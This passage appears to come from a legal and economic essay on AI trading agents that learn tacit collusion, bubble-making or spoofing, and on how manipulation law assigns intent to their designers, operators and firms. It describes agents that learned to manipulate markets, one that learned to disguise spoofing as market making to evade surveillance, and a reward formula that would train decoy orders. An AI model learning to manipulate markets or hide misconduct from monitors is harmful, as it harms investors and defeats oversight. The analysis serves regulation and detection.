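Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents that could not communicate, and found that they often earned more than competitive profits. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, gives two reasons. When there was little random trading, the agents learned a trigger strategy in which they held back until the price crossed a threshold, which suggested that somebody had cheated, and then traded aggressively. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back because they had wrongly learned to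 avoid aggressive orders. An aggressive order might be the best choice on average but lose money on its first few attempts through bad luck. The agent's estimate of the order's value then falls, so the agent stops choosing it and the estimate never recovers. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, neither mechanism produced collusion.

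Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper's abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair, because the word ordinarily implies a secret agreement. But it doesn't affect the finding that prices contained less information and the market became less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price.

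Tran and Yu tested whether such agents enforce their restraint. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for a single period, and compared the other agent's behavior in the two markets. Their Q-learners had moved 86 percent of the way from the competitive outcome to the cartel outcome. But the other agent didn't react at all, and the cheater gained 23 percent of a normal period's profit. Agents that considered only the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more. When there was little random trading, the other agent did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

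These results support Goldstein's account of "artificial stupidity" and cast some doubt on how well the trigger strategies work. The test could also help investigators, because it can distinguish an agent that punishes from one that has merely learned to be timid, even when their trading records are identical.

Manipulation law is hard to apply to an agent that simply trades less, because such an agent posts no misleading orders and doesn't push the price away from the asset's value. It only leaves the price less accurate than it would be under competition.

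### Agents that plan a bubble

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up study by the same three economists, comes much closer to manipulation. Its simulated market contains informed speculators, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who would normally correct a wrong price but have limited means to do so. The speculators are learning agents with a planning module that helps them anticipate how a trade now will change the situation later. The basic Q-learners in the first study only reacted to past results.

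When good news arrives, the planning agents buy more than the news justifies. The rising price attracts the trend-following investors, and the agents sell to them before the price returns to the asset's true value. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news. Goldstein reports that the basic Q-learners didn't do this.

Coordinating to create a bubble is harder than coordinating to hold back. Once the price is far too high, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others do. And if one agent doesn't take part and no large bubble forms, the others have little opportunity to punish it. The agents still learned price-threshold rules that overcame both problems without communication. When the trend-following investors reacted strongly enough to past prices, the agents settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile.

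The agents' objective was profit, so they found manipulation themselves, as in Mizuta's experiment. The researchers did choose a market with investors who could be exploited and gave the agents the ability to plan, but neither choice was an instruction to create bubbles. If three firms each ran one such agent, a prosecutor would have to explain a joint scheme that had no planner and no agreement, a problem that a single agent does not raise. Each firm's records would contain an ordinary reward function, and there would be no messages between the firms. The spoofing ban would not apply either, because all the trades would be real.

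### Language models as traders

Experiments since 2025 have also used large language models, which receive a written description of the market and reply with orders. These models need no training in that market, and they can leave notes and messages that an investigator could read.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, put five buyers and five sellers, all language models, into a market for 30 rounds. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Pressure to make more profit made them collude sooner and to a greater degree, while regulatory oversight made them collude less. Such pressure is common on trading desks and isn't an instruction to collude. But collusion by message leaves much better evidence than the planning agents' silent coordination.

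Tran and Yu found much less coordination among language models that traded on private information. Their prompt asked the models to maximize total profit and never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment. The models included GPT-5.5, two smaller OpenAI models and seven open-weight models. None of them punished a cheating rival, and they earned no more than competitive traders would have. Some appeared to collude in busy markets only because they placed orders of roughly the same size regardless of how much other trading there was, which also made them look fiercely competitive in quiet markets.

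The models' messages did not reliably predict their actions. When Tran and Yu let traders based on the model Qwen3-8B send one message per period, about 80 percent of the messages proposed acting together. No trader made a threat, and none responded when another cheated. In a separate price-setting game, several models wrote about price wars, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated against a price cut. A message such as "let's both trade less" would look damning in court if a human trader had sent it, but a language model's message might have no connection with its later orders.

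Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, looked for spoofing more directly. They gave two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a legitimate job, either buying 40 lots cheaply or making a market while holding no more than 30 lots. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model could send orders once a minute. In most sessions the price responded to the imbalance in the order book, so misleading orders could have moved it. They used automatic rules to search for large or layered orders that the model cancelled after a fill on the opposite side.

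Those rules flagged no spoofing pattern in 1,680 sessions. The only alerts came from market-making sessions in which a model traded against its own waiting order. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions without preventive controls, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Such trades can make a market look more active than it is, but here they look more like carelessness than manipulation. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would escape the surveillance rules, it refused in all 240 rounds.

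The result is reassuring about those two models, but it provides little evidence about agents that learn from rewards. The models made only about a dozen decisions per session and weren't trained on the profits, whereas Byrd's agent and the planning agents arrived at manipulation through long practice. The result may therefore not hold for a language model that a firm trains on its trading results.

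### From simulation to live markets

Goldstein considers the simulation results "quite credible" for real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory because they know they are being watched, but this doesn't affect trading algorithms. The greater uncertainty is whether the simulated market resembles a real one, since the same behavior can earn an agent very different rewards in each.

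The first difference is price impact. Every agent that learned to manipulate did so in a market where its orders moved prices either by a rule the researchers had chosen or through other traders they had programmed. Mizuta's agent stopped manipulating when its trades no longer affected prices. In the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues designed, manipulation was always possible in theory, but at realistic volatility even knowing the full rule didn't produce a measurable profit.

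The other traders are also easier to keep exploiting than real ones would be. The zero-intelligence traders in the benchmark study never learn that somebody is distorting the average, and the trend followers keep buying into bubbles. Real investors who lose money repeatedly may change strategy or leave. However, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents trained on similar data, or built on the same model, may make the same errors. If many firms' agents followed trends for that reason, a manipulating agent would have more to exploit than it would among people who make different mistakes.

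The simulations mostly leave out surveillance, so the profit-seeking agents could repeat a scheme indefinitely without an exchange asking questions or a broker closing the account. A real firm facing those risks might stop its agent early or penalize it in training for patterns that trigger alerts. Such a penalty could teach the agent to avoid manipulation or to disguise it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to make its spoofing look like legitimate market making.

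There seems to be no public case of an agent that learned by itself to manipulate a live market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. In the spoofing cases against Coscia and Sarao, people had specified what the programs should do.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no trading agent has learned to manipulate a real market. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so he and his colleagues rely on simulations. An order sent by a learned policy looks the same in an exchange's records as one sent by a written rule, so an exchange could have seen a case of learned manipulation without recognizing it.

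## Whether the intent of designers, operators or firms can stand in

Suppose an exchange does notice that an agent has learned to spoof, and traces the orders to a trading firm. The firm's lawyers could argue that nobody broke the law:

1. The offence requires intent.
2. A computer program cannot have intent in law.
3. No person intended the pattern of orders.
4. Therefore nobody committed the offence.

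The first premise is true of the spoofing ban and of price manipulation but too broad for manipulation law as a whole, because some rules require only recklessness. The second premise holds for now, whether or not a program could have an intent of its own. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about everyone who helped build or run the agent.

### The claim that no person intended it

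Bathaee (2018) defends the third premise with an invented example in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. A designer gives a neural network share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and tells it to maximize profit. Within months it makes money consistently. It rapidly places and withdraws orders, and has learned to repost news articles before and after its trades. One of the shares crashes, the network profits, and investors sue over phantom orders and false statements. The designer replies that he asked only for profit and that the reposting surprised him. Bathaee concludes that if the law asks whether the designer intended the effect, "there will almost never be any liability".

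His two reasons are that the designer could not foresee which strategy the network would find and that nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Both reasons are weaker today, at least for spoofing. Byrd's experiment and the theorem by Cartea and colleagues are public, so the designer of a market-making agent can foresee that it might spoof, even without knowing when. An investigator can also run a saved copy of the network in simulated markets to find out what its large orders do, without reading its internal numbers. If the large orders help the agent only when other traders react to the imbalance they create, they work as decoys.

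Bathaee's conclusion is harder to dismiss where the law requires purpose, because a person can foresee a result without wanting it. He cites *Braman v. CME Group* (2015), in which a federal judge in Chicago held that a private manipulation claim requires the "conscious object of influencing prices", and that knowing one's actions might affect the futures market is not enough. In Bathaee's view, a designer who could have prohibited spoofing in the program but didn't was probably just negligent.

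A reward can also produce behaviour that its designer didn't want. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, describes an agent that learned to win the boat-racing game CoastRunners by chasing targets along the course instead of finishing the race. This behaviour doesn't show that its builders intended it to skip the finish.

Still, besides choosing the reward, people choose the market a trading agent trains in, decide which trained version to keep, release it, and leave it running. The third premise is true only if nobody wanted the pattern at any of these points. For example, an engineer might train 20 versions of a market maker with different risk penalties and find that the three most profitable ones spoof. An engineer who picks the best one from a list of profits does not intend to spoof, but one who has looked at the orders and picks it because the decoy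 orders work so well does, even though the reward function is the same in both cases.

A person can have manipulative intent without thinking about each order. The jury convicted Coscia even though he never considered his software's orders individually. His intent came from a general plan he had formed before the trading started. A person who chooses an agent because it spoofs has a similar plan but knows less about the details.

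### From the agent's orders to a person's mind

The most direct route is to prove that the designer intended the manipulation. A designer who builds or selects an agent to produce a manipulative order pattern has the same purpose as a trader who enters the orders by hand. Federal law treats a person who willfully causes an act as if they had done it themselves, so the designer cannot use the program's role as a defense.

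An operator may learn about the pattern only after the agent's release. In tort law, Bathaee notes, a person intends a result if they want it or know that it is substantially certain. On that definition, an operator who knows that the agent will cancel its large orders intends the cancellations, but so does an honest market maker who cancels 99 percent of orders. To distinguish them, a court would have to require more specific knowledge, such as knowledge that the agent withdraws its large orders whenever they are about to fill. Even this might not be enough, because under the CFTC's guidance on spoofing, recklessness is insufficient and it is unclear whether knowledge is enough. Prosecutors may not need to settle the point, because a jury can infer that someone who knew about the decoy orders and kept collecting the profits wanted those orders placed.

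A person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can also count as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. An engineer who suspects an agent of spoofing and switches off its order log so that nobody can check would probably qualify, but one who just never looked would not.

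Recklessness is easier to prove, but under Rule 180.1 the orders must also amount to a deceptive device. The Seventh Circuit held in the JPMorgan case that an order implies a wish to trade. If so, a firm that lets an agent it has not examined send orders in its name is arguably like a person who vouches for a statement without caring whether it is true, which can be fraud. The Chicago exchange operator CME also has its own Rule 575, reproduced by Starkweather and Nelken, which prohibits orders that the trader intends to cancel and, separately, orders sent with "reckless disregard for the adverse impact" on orderly trading. The second prohibition could cover a learning agent's owner who had no intent to cancel, but the exchange would impose the penalty.

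| Route | Spoofing ban | Price manipulation (Rule 180.2) and Section 9(a)(2) | Rules 180.1 and 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent in the design or reward | Yes, if someone wanted the orders cancelled | Yes, if someone wanted an artificial price (180.2) or wanted to induce others to trade (9(a)(2)) | Yes, if someone wanted to deceive |
| Knowledge gained after release | Unsettled | Only as evidence of purpose | Yes |
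| Wilful blindness | Unsettled, like knowledge | Only as weak evidence of purpose | Yes |
| Recklessness | No | No | Yes under 180.1, and in most courts under 10b-5 |

The table covers civil cases. The willfulness requirement in criminal cases makes the last three routes much harder to use.

### What a company knows

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, what employees do within the scope of their jobs counts as the company's act. Federal criminal law usually also requires that the employee meant to benefit the company, at least in part. So if one trader at a firm wanted the agent to spoof, the firm is liable along with the trader.

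The case is harder when no employee knows all the relevant facts. A compliance analyst might know that the agent cancels nearly all its large orders, an engineer that it sells mostly when the book is buy-heavy, and the head of trading that profits have doubled since the agent's release. Together, these facts strongly suggest spoofing.

American courts disagree about whether a firm's state of mind can be established by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The customer had used several cheques at a time, each below the reporting limit, and the trial judge let the jury combine the employees' knowledge. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, the appeals court in New Orleans refused to do this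 and looked for a guilty state of mind in the individual officials who had made or approved the false statements.

The Seventh Circuit took a middle position in *Tellabs* (2008). If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, the court reasoned, somebody senior must have known the claim was false, even if the plaintiffs could not say who. A court might draw a similar inference against a firm whose agent spent a year earning most of its profit from obvious decoy orders.

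Several employees' observations can together reveal a fact that none of them knew, but their innocent purposes don't add up to a guilty one. Collective knowledge might therefore help the CFTC under Rule 180.1, in a court that accepts it, but it probably can't satisfy the spoofing ban, which requires purpose.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the impasse is avoidable. It describes legal intent as a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and says that courts routinely infer, impute or even invent it. Company liability supports this description, since courts attribute intent to corporations without believing that they literally want anything. But courts today normally impute to a company an intent that one of its employees had. Imputing an intent that no employee had would go further, and would be a large step in a criminal case.

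### A program's trades and its programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind counts when a program trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 percent of the market-making on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program, which lost access to outside prices, and the order book thinned out. The exchange's software wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of being unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

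B2C2, another market maker, offered the best price. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had given its program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running when the order book was empty. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, normally worth some 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it. But both programs had acted automatically, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The majority held that the buyers had made no mistake about the terms of the contracts, which was enough to defeat the main version of this defence. It also considered what B2C2 knew, working backwards from the program's output to the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen, because the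 program did only what he had told it to do. The test was whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the price, and had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. The court found that he had not, since the price was mainly a precaution and he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

The court considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the code and anything that he, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trades took place. A person who discovers a mistake and leaves the program on to exploit it is in no better position than one who planned to exploit it from the start. The court also treated wilful blindness as actual knowledge.

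This reasoning is hard to apply to a learned policy because it starts from why somebody programmed a particular output. Boonen could explain why he had chosen 10 bitcoin, but nobody chose to have a learning agent post 2,000 shares at the best bid in a sell-heavy book. One engineer may have written the reward function, another built the simulator and a third picked the final version. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019), writing about the trial ruling, expected difficulty even with an ordinary team of programmers, and more if the programmer had not fixed the price limits in advance. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* also expresses doubt that the programmer's knowledge is the right thing to examine when a decision comes from machine learning.

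The court's distinction between deterministic programs and others does not quite fit an agent that learns. The court defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and added that such a program cannot develop its own responses. A Q-learning agent that has finished training may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because it developed its responses in training. Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had chosen the response himself. If nobody had chosen a program's responses, a court would have no obvious person to question, even if the program were predictable.

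The rule about later knowledge is easier to transfer. It does not matter who or what created the pattern if somebody discovered it and left the agent running to profit from it. However, *Quoine* was a contract dispute about knowledge, and an American court would not have to follow it in a case about intent to cancel.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. He pointed out that B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. His test would work equally well for a learning agent because it doesn't require a programmer who chose the output. It suits a dispute over who should keep 3,092 bitcoin, but it depends on what a hypothetical person would have realized, which is closer to negligence than to the specific intent that American price-manipulation law requires.

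### A reward for cancelled orders

Azzutti distinguishes four scenarios of algorithmic manipulation by the degree of human involvement: AI as a victim, traditional unintended consequences, conscious misuse by humans, and autonomous misconduct by AI. In the last one, an agent finds a manipulative strategy that its users did not intend and may be unable to explain. Gensler (2024), then chair of the SEC, used a similar scale of programmable, predictable and unpredictable harm in a speech, taking it from a paper that former SEC commissioner Kara Stein had co-written. Both scales are useful, but liability depends on more than how the agent found its strategy. It can also depend on what the firm knew, which may differ between two firms whose agents learned to spoof in exactly the same way.

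The clearest case for liability is a reward that pays for the effect of cancelled orders:

reward = trading profit + bonus × favourable price move caused by orders the agent then cancels

A large order that fills earns no bonus, so the agent learns to post orders that move the price and to withdraw them in time. The designer has not told the agent to place decoys, and may not know what sizes or prices it will use. But the formula rewards exactly what the spoofing ban prohibits. The formula is better evidence of the designer's intent than the benchmark reward in Shearer and Rauterberg's experiment, because nobody needs to give a trading agent a bonus for orders that don't trade.

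The designer might say that the agent was meant for research, perhaps to produce examples of spoofing for a surveillance system. That explanation would be good while the agent stayed in a laboratory but poor once it had gone live. If the designer or a colleague released it knowing what the reward did, the evidence would support a charge of spoofing, and probably charges of fraud and attempted price manipulation. An executive who approved the release without reading the reward formula would not share that intent, but the firm would still be liable for the designer's intent.

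### A known risk and no test

In the second case, the reward is ordinary profit minus a risk penalty. The designer knows from the research that such agents tend to spoof, but releases one without testing it.

Proving what the designer read may be easy. In a 2026 memo on spoofing charges against a fund founder, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that notes and search histories can be powerful evidence of fraudulent intent. But searches for papers on spoofing agents would not by themselves show that the designer wanted the agent to spoof, since a careful designer would have read the same papers.

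Recklessness fits much better. The designer knew of a serious risk, and testing the agent in a simulated market would have cost little compared with the possible harm, so skipping the test is hard to justify. The CFTC could therefore bring a case under Rule 180.1 if it could also show deception. Bathaee might call the failure to test negligent, but he was writing about designers who, unlike this one, could not foresee the strategy.

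The strength of the case depends on the agent. Nandi and colleagues found no spoofing by their two language models, so someone who released a similar system might honestly have thought the risk was small. A designer who trained a market maker purely for profit, in a simulator where other traders followed the imbalance, would have less excuse.

For wilful blindness, the CFTC would need to show that the designer thought this particular agent was highly likely to spoof and deliberately avoided finding out. Cancelling a test that a colleague had already scheduled might be deliberate avoidance, but forgetting to test or being too busy is not. Even with proof of wilful blindness, the CFTC could not establish a violation of the spoofing ban itself unless the evidence showed that the designer hoped the agent would spoof.

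### An alert and an agent left running

In the third case, the firm has no reason for suspicion when it releases the agent on Monday. On Wednesday its surveillance system flags 40 sequences in which the agent posted a large order, filled a small one on the other side and cancelled the large one. The head of trading reads the alert on Thursday, notes that the agent is having its best week, and leaves the agent running.

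What the head of trading learned on Thursday cannot supply the intent behind Monday's orders. Whether it can for Friday's orders depends on what the alert revealed. A single alert may be a false alarm, and may show only that someone should investigate. A firm that reduced the agent's order sizes and spent Friday examining the records would have a reasonable defence. If the review confirmed that the agent withdrew large orders whenever they were about to fill, and the firm still let it trade the following week, the head of trading would know what the orders were for.

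That knowledge, or even reckless disregard of the alert, could satisfy Rule 180.1. Under the spoofing ban, prosecutors would ask the jury to infer that the head of trading had adopted the agent's pattern as the firm's own strategy. Their case would be stronger than the one against Thakkar, Sarao's programmer, because this firm controlled the agent and kept the profits.

The head of trading could reply that they wanted only profits and had never wanted orders to be cancelled. A jury may not believe this from someone who knew where the profits came from. The reply would be more believable if the alert had never left the compliance department. The prosecution would then need a court that accepts collective knowledge, or evidence that the head of trading had told the analysts not to pass on such alerts.

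In April 2026 four lawyers at Ropes & Gray published an article on AI and market manipulation in the *New York Law Journal*. They advised firms to document clearly what users intend a trading tool to do, and to audit its trading regularly. They also acknowledged that regulators have difficulty proving intent when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. But a memo prohibiting the agent from misleading anyone helps the firm only until an audit finds that the agent is doing so. From then on, the memo and the audit together show that the firm knew it was breaking its own rule.

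### Careful tests and a surprise

In the last case, the firm tested the agent in a simulator that responded to its orders and found nothing wrong. It also limited the size of the agent's orders and monitored its trading. The agent spoofed anyway, perhaps because real traders reacted to the order imbalance more strongly than simulated ones. The firm stopped it as soon as the pattern appeared.

The third premise is true here. Nobody wanted the pattern, knew about it, avoided finding out about it or ignored an obvious risk, so none of the routes establishes a guilty mind. Scopino reached the same result and turned to the separate duty to supervise trading systems. Gensler left the question of unpredictable harm to the courts, according to Intelligize's *Top Four Artificial Intelligence Risks on SEC's Radar*. The traders who lost money to the decoys would have no better claim under the intent-based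 rules than the regulator would.

The defence is weaker for an agent that keeps learning after release, because earlier tests do not cover what it learns later. Azzutti argues that users should always be able to control their trading algorithms, and that using one without such control is unethical. He is writing about European regulation, but an American regulator could similarly argue that a firm is reckless if it lets an agent rewrite its strategy in a live market without checking the result, because the firm has accepted an avoidable risk.

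A careful firm is immune only until it discovers the pattern, after which it is in the same position as the firm with the alert. This gives firms a reason to monitor less, since they can then stay ignorant, and therefore immune, for longer. Wilful blindness and recklessness cover the worst cases, but not a firm that does mediocre surveillance in good faith.

Bathaee proposes changing the intent tests for this reason. He would largely keep the existing rules when a program merely assists a human decision. When it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators and users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. He prefers this to strict liability, which in his view cannot encourage precautions against results that nobody can foresee. That objection is overstated for trading agents, because a firm can limit order sizes or switch an agent off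 without knowing which strategy it will learn. His sliding scale would probably clear the careful firm and hold liable the designer who skipped the test. But it would punish poor supervision under rules written for deliberate wrongdoing, some of which carry prison sentences.

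## Whether a learning agent can have intent of its own

Even if nobody at a careful firm wanted its agent to spoof, the firm's defence also depends on the agent having had no intent of its own. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), partner Joe Hall says that manipulation law has always assumed an actor "whose intent is to mislead the market", and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption.

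Several researchers have tried to define intent without mentioning consciousness, so that people could test programs for it. Most of their definitions depend on how a program's choices would change if its actions had different results.

### Outcomes that explain a choice

Someone who carries an umbrella to stay dry would leave it at home if they were sure to stay dry anyway. The umbrella also tires their arm, but a guarantee of a tired arm would not persuade them to leave it behind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into a definition. An agent that chooses action a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if, for some alternative action a′:

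U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O as it would be under a)

U is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent. The alternative becomes at least as good once it has the same outcomes. The set must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as the tired arm.

The definition suits a trading agent because the reward can serve as the utility. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, suppose the agent holds two Cisco shares in a sell-heavy book and posts a large buy order, then a sell order. The two orders produce 0.3619 fills on average. The table shows the average fills when a different order precedes the sell order, first without the results of the large buy order and then with those results occurring even though the agent didn't post it. The figures leave out the inventory penalty, which is negligible for an agent with a very low α.

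| Alternative first order | Nothing added | Buy-heavy book added | Chance of a buy fill added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small buy | 0.2753 | 0.3619 | 0.2753 | 0.3619 |
| Small sell | 0.1576 | 0.2442 | 0.3427 | 0.4293 |
| No order | 0.0902 | 0.1768 | 0.2753 | 0.3619 |

Without the buy-heavy book, no alternative does as well as the large buy order (0.3619), so the agent intends to tilt the book whichever alternative the investigator chooses. Whether it also intends the large order to fill depends on that choice. If the alternative is a small buy order, the agent does not intend the fill, because the small order would do as well given only the buy-heavy book. A small sell order, or no order, would also need the chance of a buy fill to do as well, so under either of those comparisons the agent intends both.

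A common objection to such tests is that the result depends on the chosen alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives and concede that people may disagree about the right model. However, the but-for test in *Phillips* also requires comparing the fund's trades with those it would have made without the intent to deceive. For a spoofing agent, the small buy order is the natural alternative because it differs from the large one only in size, which is what needs explaining.

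The choice of variables is a more serious problem. If the investigator models only how a buy-heavy order book attracts buyers, the model can support a finding that the agent intended to attract them. A finding that it intended to mislead them requires another variable for what those buyers believe. The Nasdaq data record orders but not beliefs, so the investigator would have to justify that variable with other evidence, such as testimony about how traders read the book.

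### Definitions from criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, started from criminal law, mainly English, instead of philosophy. One aim was to give programmers a definition that a court might actually share. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
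4. It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that was less likely, by its own estimate, to cause it.

The market maker in Cartea's model has up to seven actions to choose from, so it meets the first condition. It can observe the imbalance, so it meets the second condition for tilting the book. It probably doesn't meet that condition for deceiving anyone, because it can't observe what other traders believe.

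The third condition is hard for a Q-learning agent to meet, because its table contains estimates of future reward but no predictions about the market. Ashton suggests that such an agent still plans implicitly, because the value of later states feeds back into the value of earlier actions, as it does for "large buy". A court could treat this implicit planning as foresight or as mere habit.

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that a learning agent can have intent through habit alone. People do many things intentionally without thinking about them first, such as braking at a red light. However, the philosopher they rely on, Markus Schlosser, counts a habitual action as intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, such as a driver's decision to obey traffic lights. A Q-learning agent never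 consciously decided anything, so it doesn't meet this condition.

The fourth condition is too loose for trading. A market order is less likely to end in cancellation than a limit order, so anyone who cancels a limit order had an alternative that was less likely to end that way. The honest market maker would therefore directly intend nearly all its cancellations. Ashton defends the condition with the example of someone who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. Inferring an aim from the choice is reasonable there because people rarely have an innocent reason to shoot someone in the head, but traders have many innocent reasons to post a limit order.

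Ashton also defines "ulterior" intent, a commitment to do something later if certain circumstances arise. This definition could help in a spoofing case, where the question is whether the trader already meant to cancel when placing the order. A human trader can claim to have changed their mind, but a policy that has stopped learning already contains its response to every state, so an investigator can check what it would do next. If it would cancel the large order in almost every state likely to follow, the commitment to cancel existed when the order was placed. Strangely, as Ashton points out, a program with such a commitment might already be attempting a crime when somebody switches it on.

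### Testing a trained agent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but counts an outcome as intended only when the action made a difference to it. About 15 percent of the time, a neutral Cisco order book becomes buy-heavy without any large order. Under this definition, an agent that posts a large buy order when the book would have become buy-heavy anyway does not intentionally cause that change.

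Ward and colleagues' definition also covers instrumental goals, outcomes that matter only as steps towards something else. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, although its goal is only the coffee. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward. A spoofing agent's path runs from the large order to the buy-heavy book, then to more buyers, a sale and a higher reward. The agent can therefore intend to make the book buy-heavy even though its reward formula includes only wealth and inventory.

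An agent's beliefs are hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun, in which one agent had trained only on levels with a coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it.

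Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their main definition if the agent finds the best policy after every change to its environment, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A trading agent that has stopped learning doesn't meet these conditions. If an investigator copies the market maker into a simulator where large orders no longer tilt the book, the agent will probably go on posting them, because the states look the same and its table hasn't changed. This shows only that the agent hasn't learned that its orders stopped working, not that the tilt was irrelevant.

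The investigator could instead retrain the agent in the altered market, as in Mizuta's comparison of markets with and without price impact. In Cartea's model, a large order would then earn exactly as much as a small one, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the large one. A defence lawyer could rightly object that the retrained agent is a different agent, but it has the same reward and available actions, so the comparison still shows what made the large orders worthwhile.

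A quicker test would leave the policy unchanged and start it in an order book that is already buy-heavy. A spoofing agent with shares to sell would skip the large buy order and post a sell order. But an honest agent might also switch from buying to selling, because sell orders fill more easily in a buy-heavy book. Retraining is slower but distinguishes the two better, because an honest agent that posted a large order to buy shares it needed would still need them.

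*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for judging an agent's intent after the event. The method starts with one recorded run and calculates how strongly the record indicates intent. If the result is unclear, it generates and tests similar scenarios until there is enough evidence or the investigator reaches a preset limit. In a spoofing case, the scenarios might vary the agent's inventory or the length of the queues. They would come from a procedure that the other side could check, unlike the ten episodes that the FCA selected in the case against Diego Urra.

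### Intent to mislead without intent to cancel

The first test for a spoofing agent is whether it would still place the large order if the order could not change the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. In Cartea's model it would have no other reason to place the order, which is evidence of intent to mislead if the change in balance works by misleading other traders. But the American spoofing ban concerns intent to cancel before execution. The closest evidence of that intent is whether the agent gains more when its large order fills or when it doesn't.

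At five-second intervals, the Amazon agent spoofed only where it gained more from a fill. Cartea and colleagues describe this as spoofing "with the intention that the spoof order is filled". A fill was also the more likely result, since a buy order in a sell-heavy Amazon order book had a 56 percent chance of filling within five seconds.

The Amazon agent therefore meets the test for intent to mislead but seems to lack intent to cancel. Under the definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues, the agent does not intend its order to lapse unfilled, because an outcome that only lowers its reward cannot explain its choice. It resembles a trader with a fill-or-kill order, who accepts a cancellation but would rather trade. The statute's wording may not cover the agent even though its order misleads other traders.

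The Cisco agent fits the statute better at values of α where it spoofed even though a fill would have reduced its reward. At lower values it resembles the Amazon agent, so a small change in a risk setting could determine whether the statute covers an agent's conduct.

A gain from a fill is weaker evidence that the agent intended the fill. A homeowner with generous insurance might be better off after a fire without having intended one. In the Cisco table above, the chance of a fill helped to explain the large order only when that order was compared with selling or doing nothing. A gain is more useful for ruling out an intent, because it is hard to argue that an agent placed an order to avoid a fill that would have benefited it.

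A prosecutor could still point to the rest of the order. Tilting an average Cisco book takes about 2,000 shares, and at most one of them can trade in the model, so the rest are certain to lapse. Ashton's definition of "oblique" intent covers side effects that are almost certain, like the deaths of the passengers when somebody blows up a plane for the insurance money. By that definition, the agent intends to cancel nearly the whole order even if it gains when one share is filled.

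This argument depends on the unsettled question of whether knowledge is enough under the spoofing ban. In addition, the certainty comes from the model's one-share limit, which no real market has.

An exchange rule can avoid the problem by naming the two intentions separately. CME's Rule 575, as Starkweather and Nelken quote it, prohibits orders that a trader intends to cancel and also orders entered "with intent to mislead other market participants". The wording of the second prohibition describes the Amazon agent's orders well, but it still applies only to a person.

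### Rewards and internal signals

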